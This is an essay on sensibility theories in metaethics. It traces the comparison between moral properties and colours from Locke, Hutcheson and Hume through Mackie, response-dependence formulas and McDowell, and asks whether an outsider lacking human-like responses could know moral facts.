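# Sensibility theories and moral facts visible only to agents with human-like responses

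## Moral properties and colours: the background

Sensibility theories are views about what moral properties such as cruelty and kindness are, and about who can know them. John McDowell and David Wiggins developed the best-known versions in the 1970s and 1980s. On their account, an action can really be cruel, and a person who denies it can be wrong, but nobody can explain what cruelty is without mentioning the feelings of people who have learned to respond to it. They modelled moral properties on colours. A ripe tomato is red whether or not anyone is looking at it, but it is hard to say what redness is without mentioning how red things look to creatures with eyes like ours.

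Suppose that at a dinner a man does an impression of a colleague's stammer while the colleague sits across the table. Two other guests, Ruth and Carl, hear it. Ruth finds the joke cruel and Carl does not. Carl has all the ordinary information, including that the colleague stammers, that the man knew this, that the colleague went red and stopped talking, and that the colleague will probably stay away next time. Carl also reasons as well as Ruth does. He would describe the joke as one that most people enjoyed and one person did not.

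If Ruth is right, Carl has missed a fact about the joke, although he knows everything that a careful report of the evening would contain. A sensibility theorist would say he missed it because he lacks Ruth's sensibility, meaning a trained capacity to respond with feeling to features of situations and to see them as calling for that response. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, quotes the philosopher Margaret Little's comparison between seeing red things, which takes a certain sensory apparatus, and seeing cruel or kind things, which takes a certain "emotional and motivational palette". The more general claim under examination is that some moral facts are visible only to agents with human-like responses, so that a thinker with faultless logic and complete information of every other kind, human or not, might still miss them. From here on, "outsider" means such a thinker.

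The claim belongs to a dispute among moral realists, who hold that moral judgements state facts and that some of them are true, and not merely because somebody believes them. McCauley divides recent realists into two camps. Naturalists, mostly American, hold that moral properties reduce to natural ones or consist of them. British realists were more impressed by G. E. Moore, who had argued that goodness cannot be a natural property, such as being pleasant, because a person can always sensibly ask whether the things that have that property are good. They wanted moral properties to be objective but not identical to natural ones, so they had to explain what such properties could be, and colour seemed to offer a familiar model.

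### Locke's two kinds of quality

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke uses a snowball to distinguish ideas from qualities. The sensations of white, cold and round that it produces in us are ideas, and its powers to produce them are qualities. Primary qualities are solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest, and a body keeps them whatever happens to it. A grain of wheat can be divided until its parts are too small to see, and each part will still have some size and shape. Secondary qualities include colours, sounds, tastes and smells. Locke writes that these are nothing in the objects themselves but "powers to produce various sensations in us", which objects have because of the size, shape and motion of their invisible parts.

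Locke puts most weight on resemblance. A round thing really has the roundness it appears to have, whereas nothing in a violet resembles the blue people see when they look at it. His best argument concerns a fire, which produces warmth at one distance and pain closer up. Nobody thinks the pain is in the fire, and since the fire produces the warmth in the same way, Locke sees no reason to think the warmth is in it either.

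Readers can easily confuse two senses of colour in Locke. Colour as a power belongs to a snowball whether or not anyone is looking, while colour as a particular sensation lasts only while someone is looking. Locke says that if nobody had eyes, colours in this second sense would vanish and leave only their causes. Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls Locke's chapter the most influential discussion of the distinction in the history of philosophy, but adds that philosophers have neither widely accepted it nor agreed on what it means. He quotes J. L. Mackie's report that many of them believed that "whatever Locke said about primary and secondary qualities, it is wrong". The comparison between moral properties and colours can survive much of this dispute because it does not need Locke's physics. It does need colour to belong to things and also to depend, in some way, on the existence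 of creatures who can see it.

### Hutcheson and Hume on virtue and vice

The Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson applied Locke's distinction to ethics in the 1720s. He thought that people have internal senses as well as the five external ones, and that one of these internal senses, the moral sense, makes kind actions pleasing to contemplate before any thought of private advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* quotes a sentence from 1728 in which Hutcheson counts colours, sounds, tastes and smells as "only perceptions in our minds", and he placed moral approval in the same class.

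It is less clear whether Hutcheson meant that goodness itself exists only in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* describes a constitutive reading, on which being good just is causing approval, and an epistemic reading, on which goodness is already there and people detect it through approval. Hutcheson's early work says that things are called good because of the pleasant perceptions they cause. His late *System of Moral Philosophy* says that people are pleased by a virtuous character because it is excellent, and not the other way round. John Balguy, a contemporary who thought that reason discovers morality, objected that if virtue depends on instincts, as the constitutive reading implies, then it is arbitrary, because God could have given people the opposite instincts. Hutcheson replied that a benevolent God would not have done so, but this answers the objection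 only for someone who shares his theology.

In the Online Library of Liberty's edition of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, Hutcheson also imagines a rational observer with no moral sense, who compares a man whose moral sense approves of benevolence with one whose moral sense approves of malice. The observer could work out that the first man's moral sense tends to make him happier, since other people will return his kindness, and could prefer his condition for that reason. But the observer would perceive no more moral goodness in one man's moral sense than in the other's.

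David Hume compares moral properties to colours in Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), at the end of an argument that reason alone cannot find right and wrong. In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he asks the reader to imagine an oak whose sapling grows up beneath it, overtops it and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a parricide does to his parent, yet nobody blames the sapling, so guilt cannot lie in those relations. Hume answers the objection that a sapling has no will by saying that the will only causes the act and doesn't change the relations. That answer is quick, since intending someone's death looks like a relation to that death that no tree could have. Hume then looks for vice among matters of fact. A wilful murder involves passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you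 consider the object". Observers find it only when they look inward and notice a feeling of disapproval. Hume concludes that vice and virtue are like sounds, colours, heat and cold, which, according to modern philosophy, are "not qualities in objects ...".

Hume's wording changes later in the same book, where *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* treats virtue as equivalent to "the power of producing love or pride", and vice as equivalent to the power of producing humility or hatred. For Hume, this power belongs to a lasting trait of character, and the action is a sign of that trait. So Hume can be read as saying either that vice is a feeling in the mind of whoever condemns it, or that it is a power in the person condemned to arouse that feeling. The second reading is closer to Locke's view of colour.

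Neither of Hume's formulations yields a moral fact that stays hidden from a well-informed outsider such as Carl. If vice is a feeling in the observer, Carl has missed nothing about the joke or the man who told it. He lacks Ruth's feeling, but he can learn that she has it by asking her. If vice is a power to arouse the feeling, Carl may have overlooked a fact about the teller, but he can establish it by watching how the other guests react. He can also correct for distorted reactions in the way Hume describes. A diligent servant may stir more affection than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but people still do not call the servant the better man, because they judge from a steady, shared point of view. Similarly, they do not think a beautiful face less beautiful at twenty paces. A sensibility theorist who wants a moral fact that such an outsider cannot learn has to add something to the comparison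 with colours.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

The comparison came back into favour because of a problem that Mackie put in its modern form in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He called it the argument from queerness, using "queer" in its older sense of strange. In outline it runs:

1. Ordinary moral judgements claim objectivity. When Ruth says that the joke was wrong, she means that it was wrong whatever she or anyone else happens to feel or want.
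2. A property that made her judgement true would need authority built into it. Anybody who recognised it would have a reason to act, and would feel its pull, whatever their desires. Nothing else that we know of in the world is like that.
3. To detect such a property people would need a special faculty, unlike the senses, introspection or ordinary inference.
4. It is more reasonable to think that there are no such properties, and that people mistake their own attitudes for features of the world.

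Mackie concluded that ordinary moral judgements are false, a position philosophers call error theory. His argument depends mostly on its second step, and Hume had already made a similar argument against those who believed in eternal moral relations. Hume objected that, besides showing the relations, they had to prove a necessary connection between the relations and the will in every well-disposed mind, however different the minds were in other respects. He thought that nobody could prove this.

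Comparing moral properties to colours seems to make them less strange. In McCauley's reconstruction of the reasoning, colours are ordinary features of things, and they continue to exist when nobody perceives them, yet they are essentially related to perceivers with the right equipment. If moral properties are like that, people can detect them with the emotional equipment that a normal upbringing gives them, and need no mysterious faculty. Their link with motivation also becomes less puzzling, since a capacity that partly involves feeling might be expected to motivate the person who uses it.

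Critics soon pointed out that the comparison with colours gives only limited help. Seeing that a tomato is red gives nobody a reason to do anything, so the comparison does more to answer Mackie's third step than his second. McDowell answered the second by insisting that a value deserves its response and does not merely cause it. The comparison also will not reassure anyone who thinks colours are perceptions in the mind. McCauley records attacks from both sides. Simon Blackburn, who denies that there are values in the world to be perceived, thought that moral properties differ from colours in too many ways, and Jonathan Dancy, a realist, thought that the comparison gave too weak a realism. By 2007 fewer philosophers openly supported the comparison. McCauley defends it on the grounds that its supporters only ever offered an analogy and that McDowell himself was quick to mention the differences.

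### Four accounts of the same judgement

There are broadly four accounts of what is going on when Ruth judges the joke cruel.

Robust realism is the view that moral facts exist and do not depend on anyone's responses. On this view, the joke would still have been wrong even if all human beings had been made to find such things delightful. Ruth's feelings may help her notice the wrongness, as a practised ear helps a mechanic notice a fault in an engine, but an outsider might be able to detect it in some other way.

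Projectivism is the view that people project their feelings onto a world that contains no values. On this view, the dinner contained an impression, some laughter and a hurt colleague, and the badness Ruth saw in it came from her own distaste. Mackie thought that this made judgements like hers false, while Blackburn thinks they are legitimate because their function has always been to express attitudes.

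On the dispositional account, cruelty is a tendency to cause a certain response in certain people under certain conditions, whether or not the response is deserved. This tendency is Hume's power in the object, and its existence is an ordinary fact that an outsider could discover by surveying people. Balguy's complaint applies directly to this account, since a change in the people would seem to change the value.

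Sensibility theory replaces causing a response with meriting one. An object merits a response when it makes that response correct, as danger makes fear correct. For the joke to be cruel is for it to merit a particular kind of response, and neither the cruelty nor the response is explained before the other. Cupp (2004), in *A Sensible Ethics*, calls his theory of value dispositional, but he defines a thing as having a moral property when it merits a motivational response in suitably receptive beings. In the terms used here, his theory is therefore closer to McDowell's than to Hume's.

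### Four things an outsider might lack

A moral fact could be hidden from Carl in at least four senses, which concern sorting, understanding, acquaintance and motivation. This is a working division, and none of the philosophers discussed so far draws it in quite this form, although parts of it are old.

Sorting is applying a concept to the right cases. If Carl heard a hundred jokes and called the wrong ones cruel, he would be wrong about the concept's extension, the set of things to which it correctly applies. The facts about cruelty would then be "hidden" from him in the plainest sense, because he could not tell true statements about which jokes were cruel from false ones.

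Carl might sort cases exactly as Ruth does and still not understand the point of grouping them that way. Perhaps he has studied her verdicts for years and become good at predicting the next one, but has no idea why mocking a stammer belongs with leaving one child in a class off the party list, and not with mocking a pompous minister.

Acquaintance is direct experience of the value, in this case Ruth's experience of the joke's cruelty. Locke remarks that a painter who has never asked what causes white may have a more distinct idea of it than a philosopher who has studied the causes. Conversely, a philosopher blind from birth might know exactly which surfaces are white and why. She would lack the experience of white, but it is a further question whether she would also lack any knowledge of the surfaces.

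Motivation is being moved by the value. Hume thought it "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". If he is right, Carl could see perfectly well that the joke was cruel, miss nothing, and still not care. But McDowell, in a passage that McCauley quotes, denies that anyone can share a virtuous person's view of what a situation requires and see no reason to act accordingly. On that view, Carl's indifference is evidence that he has not seen what Ruth sees, so a lack of motivation counts as a lack of understanding.

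How far the four can be separated depends on the theory. Hutcheson believed that a single quality, kind affection (concern for the good of others), wins moral approval everywhere. His rational observer could learn to track kind affection and so sort actions as reliably as any human being, while having no idea of moral goodness and no inclination to approve of anything. Sensibility theorists usually doubt that the things an evaluative concept covers share any pattern that a person could state in non-evaluative terms, so they deny that sorting could be so easy. If they are wrong, an outsider could reach all the right verdicts and lack only the ideas and inclinations behind them.

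## The formula that ties a moral property to a response

Hume's description of virtue as "the power of producing love or pride" leaves open whose love counts, and on what occasions. Philosophers now write claims like his in a form that has a place for each missing detail. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the following holds necessarily or a priori:

x is M if and only if S would respond to x with R in C.

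M is the property under discussion, S is a person or group of people, R is a response, and C is a set of circumstances. Each theorist has to supply S, R and C. "A priori" means that anyone who grasps the concepts could come to know the formula by thinking, without observation or experiment. Rough versions for red, disgusting and wrong might run:

- x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight.
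- x is disgusting if and only if most people would feel disgust on seeing or smelling x close up.
- x is wrong if and only if people who knew the facts and had no stake in the matter would disapprove of x.

The formula alone is not a theory, since almost anything fits it. The encyclopedia gives an absurd version for "wrong" in which S is J. Edgar Hoover, R is a snicker and C is the start of the morning. Less absurd versions also face counterexamples. At the dinner, Carl knew the facts and had no stake in the matter, yet he did not disapprove of the joke. A defender of the formula must either conclude that the joke was not wrong or narrow S, perhaps to most people or to people with ordinary sympathies.

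On the dispositional account, the formula is true because the moral property M is the tendency to cause response R in subjects S under conditions C. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) assumes for the sake of argument that wrongness is a tendency to produce disapproval in certain beings under certain conditions. He adds that a fully developed account would probably need a more complex response than disapproval.

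### Why a true formula may show no dependence

A square tile looks square to normal people in normal conditions, and tiles that are not square generally don't. So the formula for square has the same form as the formula for red. Yates (2008), in a survey article also called *Response-Dependence*, compares the two to explain a distinction drawn by Crispin Wright. Both formulas may be true, but Wright thinks they differ in their "order of determination". With square, there is already a fact about which things are square, and good judges detect it, so their judgements reflect the concept's extension. With red, it is at least plausible that a thing belongs in the extension because it would look red to good judges in good light, in which case their judgements determine the extension.

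Plato raised the same issue in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either way, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, so an "if and only if" statement does not show which side explains the other.

Wright's test is meant to settle whether judges determine which things have a property. It starts from a version of the formula that nobody could deny, such as "x is square if and only if x would look square to people who can identify shapes accurately, in conditions that are good for judging shape". Anyone can know this a priori, but only because the judges and conditions are defined as whatever it takes to get the answer right. The same trick would work for any property that people can detect. Wright then replaces these empty descriptions with substantial ones, such as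 "people with statistically normal eyesight" and "well lit and in plain view". If the formula is still knowable a priori, Wright sees the beginnings of a case that the judges determine which things have the property.

"Square" fails the test because we have to compare what people with ordinary eyes see with a ruler's measurements to learn that they see squares as squares. Human eyes could have turned out to stretch everything slightly from top to bottom. "Red" seems to pass because there is no independent measure of redness against which anyone could check normal eyesight in daylight. "Disgusting" seems to pass even more easily.

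Yates cannot see how anyone would know a formula tying a property to a response a priori unless the concept of the property just is the concept of a tendency to produce the response. He also thinks that formulas with the same concept on both sides, such as "red things are those that would look red", will probably turn out not to be a priori. One way to avoid this repetition for red is to use a label for the kind of experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes, so that the word "red" no longer appears on the right-hand side.

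The word "wrong" does badly on the test. Suppose that S stands for most adults, and that C requires them to be calm and well informed. Someone who fully understands the word can still deny that whatever such people disapprove of is wrong, as a reformer in a slave-owning society might have done, so the formula is not a priori. It becomes a priori if S stands for people of good moral judgement, but this is the same trick that worked for "square", because "good moral judgement" means whatever it takes to get moral questions right. Wright reached a similar conclusion about moral judgement in a 1988 paper. Deciding whether somebody is a suitable judge of moral questions already requires taking a view on moral questions.

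This result does not show that wrongness is like squareness. A formula with moral terms on both sides can still help explain how moral concepts are related, and Wiggins defended his version on that basis. But such a formula doesn't reduce wrongness to facts of any other kind.

### Ways of filling the slots

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that depend on concepts of our responses, or are interdependent with them. The word "interdependent" allows for views like McDowell's, on which neither the value nor the response comes first. Johnston used "response-dispositional" for a narrower class, concepts of a tendency to produce a mental response in certain subjects under certain conditions. Brynjarsdóttir (2007), in *Instances of Instantiation*, gives "nauseating" and "tiresome" as examples.

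Johnston's paper was one of three in a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Michael Smith's opening paper explains the appeal of such theories. It starts from three claims that look plausible separately but inconsistent together. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs. The second is that a person who judges an action right normally has some motivation to do it. The third is that motivation requires desire, which is distinct from belief, so no belief could guarantee it. A dispositional theorist hopes to keep all three by saying that the belief is about desire. Smith (2009), in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value*, takes the judgement that something is desirable to be the belief that one would want it if one were in a certain state, roughly that of being fully rational.

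David Lewis defended the most carefully worked-out version. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, reprint) defines a value as anything of the right sort that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis asks what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition is a necessary truth. He takes valuing to be desiring to desire, so an addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, picturing vividly and in detail how it would be if it came about. Information alone isn't enough, since someone can know every statistic about loneliness in old age without having imagined a week of it. "We" are the speaker and others with similar dispositions.

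Lewis said that his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. On this theory, people can still be wrong about value, because they can misjudge how they would respond if they imagined the thing properly. Lewis called the theory "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a label Nolan (2021) quotes in *What Would Lewis Do?*.

Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory puts the improvements into S. The observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly, has no personal interests or passions that bear on the case, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On this view, an action is right if such an observer would approve of it. Without the requirement of normality, an observer with Carl's feelings and perfect information would qualify.

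Theorists also disagree about R. Wright preferred a judgement to a feeling, because the relevant feelings already involve concepts. He thought, for example, a person with no concept of the funny could not be amused. Lewis objected that if valuing were only believing, nothing in the concept would explain why it is a favourable attitude. Yates reports a further problem with Wright's proposal. If judgements of goodness are supposed to settle which things are good, it is hard to see what they are about before they have settled it.

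Unlike the others, Philip Pettit's version concerns concepts rather than properties. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes how people learn the word "red" from things that look red to them. They want to use the word for a shared property, so when their impressions disagree, they look for factors to discount, such as odd lighting. Favourable conditions are those that remain after such factors are discounted. It is then a priori that a thing counts as red if and only if it would look red in favourable conditions. People identify the property by how things look, but looking red need not be part of what the property is. It may be an ordinary physical property, such as a pattern of reflected light.

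### Objections to the dispositional account

Anyone who identifies wrongness with a tendency to cause disapproval faces the Euthyphro question of whether people disapprove of an act because it is wrong, or it is wrong because they disapprove. On the first answer, the act was wrong before anyone disapproved of it. On the second, the disapproval seems to have no basis. Dispositional theorists have to give the second answer. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, thinks that this reverses the explanation, and that an action causes the relevant response because it is right and we are sensitive to what is right.

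Dispositional theorists can reply by separating wrongness from the features that make an action wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with utility: maximising utility might be what makes an action right without being what rightness is. Similarly, Ruth disapproves because the man mocked a stammer in front of the person who has it, and these grounds for disapproval don't include the joke's wrongness. Its wrongness is then its tendency to draw disapproval from people like her. This answers the charge that the disapproval is groundless, but it does not show that mocking a stammer deserves disapproval, and the verdicts would still seem to change if people came to disapprove of different things.

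Johnston raised a related difficulty about colour, known as the missing-explanation argument. People ordinarily accept that a tomato tends to look red to them because it is red. Suppose that "red" just means "tends to look red to normal people in normal conditions", so that the equivalence is necessary and a priori. Then swapping one phrase for the other should not turn a good explanation into an empty one. But the swap gives "the tomato tends to look red because it tends to look red", so Johnston concluded that "red" does not have this meaning. Yates points out that the property of redness could still turn out to be the tendency, even if our concept of red is not the concept of a tendency.

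Peter Menzies and Pettit replied that "because it is red" explains why the tomato looks red on a given occasion, and that a tendency can explain its own exercise, as brittleness explains why a glass broke. Yates is not sure that tendencies cause anything. If they don't, he thinks, people project response-dependent properties onto the world instead of detecting them. The same worry applies to Ruth at the dinner. She would naturally say that she was angry because the joke was cruel, but if cruelty is a tendency to make people angry, she has explained very little.

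Johnston raises a different problem in his own contribution to the symposium. People commend something when they call it a value. The claim that we would value it after imagining it fully is a prediction about ourselves, and a person can accept that prediction and still ask why it should count in the thing's favour. Smith's discussion of deliberation shows why this matters. People judge that an option is desirable in order to decide what to do, and he finds it hard to make sense of somebody who deliberates, reaches that judgement and then says "so what?". That response seems reasonable if the judgement is replaced by the prediction.

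Lewis can reply that his definition need not be obvious, because it is meant to be analytic only on some ways of making our vague concept of value precise. And a person who learns that she would want to want something if she pictured it properly will often feel some pull towards it. But Johnston was asking whether she ought to feel it. His remedy was to put reason into the formula, so that something is a value when there is good reason to value it. Smith's appeal to full rationality works in a similar way, since "you would want this if you were thinking straight" sounds like advice. Both remedies give up part of Lewis's ambition, because the right-hand side of the formula now contains a term such as "reason" or "rational" that may itself need a normative explanation.

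Hardly anyone says that wrongness depends on what people disapprove of when they are drunk, misinformed or in a temper. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles response-dependence theorists to exclude such responses by idealising S and C. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to consult an accurate watch, because it tracks something that does not depend on watches. Robust realists can say the same about calm and informed judges. Theorists who think that the responses make the facts cannot, since on their view there are no independent facts for the better responses to track. If they idealise only because the theory would otherwise give embarrassing verdicts, the idealisation is ad hoc. Koons reports a similar argument by Hallvard Lillehammer, that a response-dependent account of why some circumstances are privileged leads to a regress or a circle.

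The best replies defend some idealisations and not others. David Sobel has argued that a desire is for a thing as it really is. Someone who wants the drink in front of him because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol, doesn't want what is in the glass. This gives a reason to count informed responses without assuming independent facts about value. The argument supports idealising information and perhaps vivid imagination, which is most of what Lewis needs. It does not support idealising impartiality, because a man can know exactly what is in the glass and still want it for himself. For impartiality, theorists could borrow Hume's explanation that people need a steady and shared point of view to talk to each other about character at all. That explains why a community would have such a concept, but not why a member should care about the result, so Johnston's problem returns.

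Koons's main objection is that no emotion corresponds to wrongness in the way the formula requires of R. Theft may make one person angry and disgust another, and neither is mistaken. He describes a Tibetan monk who survived an attack in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk's deep sadness was about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Others might respond with anger or bitterness, and Koons thinks that none of these responses is inappropriate. Anger can also be the right response to incompetence, which is not usually a moral failing. So he thinks it would not help to replace R with "anger or disgust or sadness", because incompetence would then count as wrong. He concludes that something else determines what is wrong, and that our emotions are merely how human beings happen to respond to it.

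Jesse Prinz's account of blame, which the encyclopedia sets beside Koons's objection, suggests an answer to it. For Prinz, blame consists of a range of emotions that vary with who did what. We feel disgust when other people violate what we take to be the natural order, and shame when we violate it ourselves. If R is blame, anger at an incompetent waiter need not count, because a person can be angry with him without blaming him morally. But it is hard to say what makes an episode of anger a case of moral blame without saying that the angry person thinks the action wrong. If nobody can, the right-hand side of the formula again contains the concept of wrongness.

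Koons's argument also depends on the idea of an appropriate response, which the dispositional account does not use. The monk's sadness counts against the formula because it was appropriate, and whether a response is appropriate is separate from whether something tends to cause it. A theorist who only predicts what most informed people would feel can treat the monk as an exception. Koons says the variety of appropriate emotions is also a problem for theorists who talk of merit, although he agrees that they avoid the relativism he fears. The objection does not apply to Lewis, who uses a desire to desire as the response R. Koons criticizes theories of that kind separately, on the ground that human psychology could have been different.

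### What an outsider could find out by asking people

Suppose that a joke is cruel if and only if most adults who heard it, and knew what the guests knew, would feel indignant. Carl could then find out which jokes are cruel the way a market researcher finds out which soups are too salty. He would need a decent sample, a way to inform its members and a way to tell when they are indignant. He would not need to feel indignant himself, and he might do better than Ruth, who could be tempted to generalise from her own reactions. After enough surveys he could try to predict the result for a joke nobody had heard yet, which would be hard only because human psychology is complicated.

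Lewis's version makes the work harder but doesn't change the kind of work involved. Carl may imagine the colleague's evening as fully as anyone can and still feel nothing, so he can't rely on his own response. But he could help other people imagine it and ask them what they would want to want. He would have to be careful with the word "value", because on Lewis's view "we" are the speaker and those like him. If Carl says that kindness is a value, he may be saying something false, even though Ruth says something true in the same words. He would do better to talk about what is a value for people like Ruth. Firth's observer is harder to study because he doesn't exist, but Ruth can't interview him either. Both she and Carl have to work out from actual people how an improved one would respond.

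On Pettit's version, the outsider might need to ask people only at the start. Once people have tied the word "red" to a pattern of reflected light, an instrument can detect red things without seeing them as red. A moral concept would work the same way if a single non-moral property lay behind our responses, as kind affection does in Hutcheson's theory, but sensibility theorists doubt that there is such a property.

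An outsider can also have a response-dispositional concept in the narrow sense. Brynjarsdóttir finds it implausible that never having felt nausea would prevent a person from having the concept "nauseating". Such a person might share everyone else's concept and rely on their testimony to apply it, or she might have a slightly different concept. Brynjarsdóttir also notes that Johnston's definition would allow a concept of a response that nobody has ever had, and gives being bewitched as a possible example. So if cruelty were only a tendency to cause indignation, Carl could sort jokes correctly and have some idea of what he was sorting them by, but he would lack the experience of indignation and probably the motivation that comes with it.

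Carl's survey runs into problems when the formula contains a moral or normative term that nobody can replace. If S stands for people of good moral judgement, Carl can't begin until he knows whom to ask, and that is a moral question. He could ask Ruth to choose the sample, much as an anthropologist relies on local informants, and Gideon Rosen has used an imagined anthropologist to argue that facts of this sort are open to study from outside. But Carl would have no way of his own to check Ruth's choice. If R is a judgement that the joke was cruel, he can record who makes the judgement, but he can't say what he has recorded until he understands what they mean by it. And if the formula is about the response that the joke merits, even a unanimous survey wouldn't settle the question, because everyone he asked might be responding badly.

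## Deserving a response rather than causing one

McDowell built his theory around the difference between a common response and a deserved one. McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, accepts Mackie's description of moral experience. When Ruth winces at the joke, it seems to her that she is noticing something about it. McDowell complains that philosophers who treat moral judgements as mere expressions of attitude never reach that view by attending to what the judgements are like. Unlike Mackie, he doesn't think the experience is an illusion. He doesn't believe in the strange properties that Mackie attacked, but he thinks people can trust their moral experience without them, and he uses colour to show how.

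### Two senses of "objective"

In one sense, a property is objective if we can fully say what it is for a thing to have it without mentioning how the thing strikes anyone. Squareness is objective in this sense, but on McDowell's view redness is not, because for a tomato to be red is for it to be such as to look red to certain perceivers in certain conditions.

In another sense, a property is objective if it is there to be experienced and isn't created by the experience. Redness is objective in this sense. Nobody can decide to see a ripe tomato as green, and a feverish man who sees a tomato on an empty plate is mistaken.

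McDowell thinks that Mackie confused the two senses. Mackie saw that colours fail the first test, inferred that they fail the second, and concluded that common sense is wrong to put colours in things. Sasaki's Japanese commentary, *ジョン・マクダウェル「価値と二次性質」*, traces the inference to Locke's claim, which Mackie accepted, that shapes resemble our perceptions of them and colours don't. McDowell asks how Mackie could know this about two features of the same visual experience. In Sasaki's reconstruction, Mackie answers that people recognise one shape through both sight and touch, for example when a ball looks and feels round, and McDowell replies that we have similar habits of interpretation in colour vision, as when we see two shades as the same red. Sasaki warns that McDowell says little on the point and that part of the reconstruction is Sasaki's own.

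We can check the shapes we see by touch, and this does give us a reason to treat shape differently from colour. But this reason concerns the first sense of "objective". It shows that we can understand shape without relying on any one way of perceiving it, and leaves open whether colours are inventions of the people who see them.

Another argument against the reality of colours starts from science. Physicists can explain why the tomato looks red by describing its surface and the light, without mentioning redness, so redness seems unnecessary. McDowell thinks the test of what is real should instead be whether someone who accepts the explanation can consistently deny that the thing has the property. Even complete knowledge of the tomato's surface gives no one grounds to deny that the tomato is such as to look red.

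Colour therefore shows that a property can depend on perceivers for its explanation and still be there for them to find. Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, thinks that McDowell meant the comparison with values to show only this. The comparison removes an obstacle to the reality of values, but a separate argument is needed to show that they are real.

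### Danger and fear

McDowell's argument starts from a difference between colours and virtues. A red thing is such as to cause a certain experience, but a virtue, he writes, is also "such as to merit" a certain attitude. He explains the difference using fear, which people usually find less contentious than moral feeling.

Suppose three walkers are on the same path. The first sees an adder and freezes. The second sees a harmless grass snake and freezes. The third sees an adder, takes it for a grass snake and strolls past. A physiologist could explain the first two reactions in much the same way, since in each case a long thin shape sets off an alarm in the brain and the legs stop. But understanding these people takes more than that. The first walker's fear makes sense because there was an adder on the path. The second walker's fear makes sense as a misfire of a tendency that is usually useful.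 The third walker felt no fear, even though the adder was something to be afraid of.

To tell the first two walkers apart, we have to suppose that some things really call for fear and others don't. McDowell concludes that nobody can explain fear this way and also hold that the world contains nothing fearful. He applied the same test to colour, but an explanation of fear also has to let people understand their own responses, which includes letting them ask whether a response was right.

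The example also shows how much the responses an object causes can differ from those it merits. Many people are afraid of spiders that can't hurt them, and few are afraid of driving on a wet motorway at night. If danger were a tendency to frighten most people, the spiders would be more dangerous than the motorway. Patkowski cites Daniel Jacobson's point that saying an object merits a response means that there are good reasons to feel it towards that object. This doesn't make the response a duty, so the third walker hasn't neglected an obligation by failing to be afraid.

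Danger is in one way too easy an example, because we can explain what makes an adder dangerous by its venom and the chance of a bite, without mentioning fear. An outsider who had never been frightened could identify dangerous things accurately. Cruelty has no such agreed measure, and McDowell admits that it is more controversial which responses values merit than which things merit fear. He adds that the point of view from which people judge such matters is itself open to argument and changes in response. He takes this as a safeguard, because people who must answer criticism can't simply make values up. Whether this is enough depends on what the criticism can draw on, which he discusses in a later lecture.

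### Parents, children and siblings

In Blackburn's metaphor, realists think moral features are the parents of our sentiments, while projectivists, following Hume, think they are the children. McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, suggests they might be siblings. He calls this a no-priority view, since neither the feature nor the sentiment comes first in the order of explanation.

McDowell argues that because projectivists explain a feature by a response, they must be able to say what the response is without using the idea of the feature. He thinks they can do this with disgust, since we can describe nausea well enough without first supposing that things have a property of disgustingness.

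Funniness is harder to explain as a projection. A projectivist might say that we find a pompous minister funny because we project an inclination to laugh onto him. But people also laugh from embarrassment, and someone who projected that kind of laughter onto the minister wouldn't see him as funny. The projectivist therefore has to specify laughter of the amused kind. If being amused by something is finding it funny, the explanation already relies on the idea of the funny. McDowell adds that people have to learn which of their laughs are amusement, and that learning this may be the same thing as learning to find things funny. He claims only that if all this is true of the comic, nobody can explain the funny as a projection of amusement, and that this failure doesn't support the idea that funniness exists independently of anyone's sense of humour.

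Blackburn had already answered that we should expect to describe our reactions in the vocabulary of the features we have projected, because we know that vocabulary best. McDowell agrees that this vocabulary would come most naturally. But if there is no other way, even in principle, to pick out the reaction, he can't see what the projectivist claims we projected.

The case of the comic is less clear than the lecture suggests. Babies laugh at peekaboo before they have any concept of the funny, and we might call them amused. If that is right, there is a simple kind of amusement that needs no concept, and projectivists could start from that. McDowell could reply that adult amusement, which includes thinking that a joke was too easy or a pun was better than it deserved to be, is not just a more practised version of the baby's response. The dispute would then be about how much of adult amusement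 the simple response can explain.

Wiggins independently reached a similar position and wrote, in a phrase McDowell quotes, that we should treat psychological states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners". He developed the idea in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987). A Japanese summary, *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」*, describes his aim as keeping subjectivism while avoiding an excessive relativism. He does this by describing how a property and a response might develop together.

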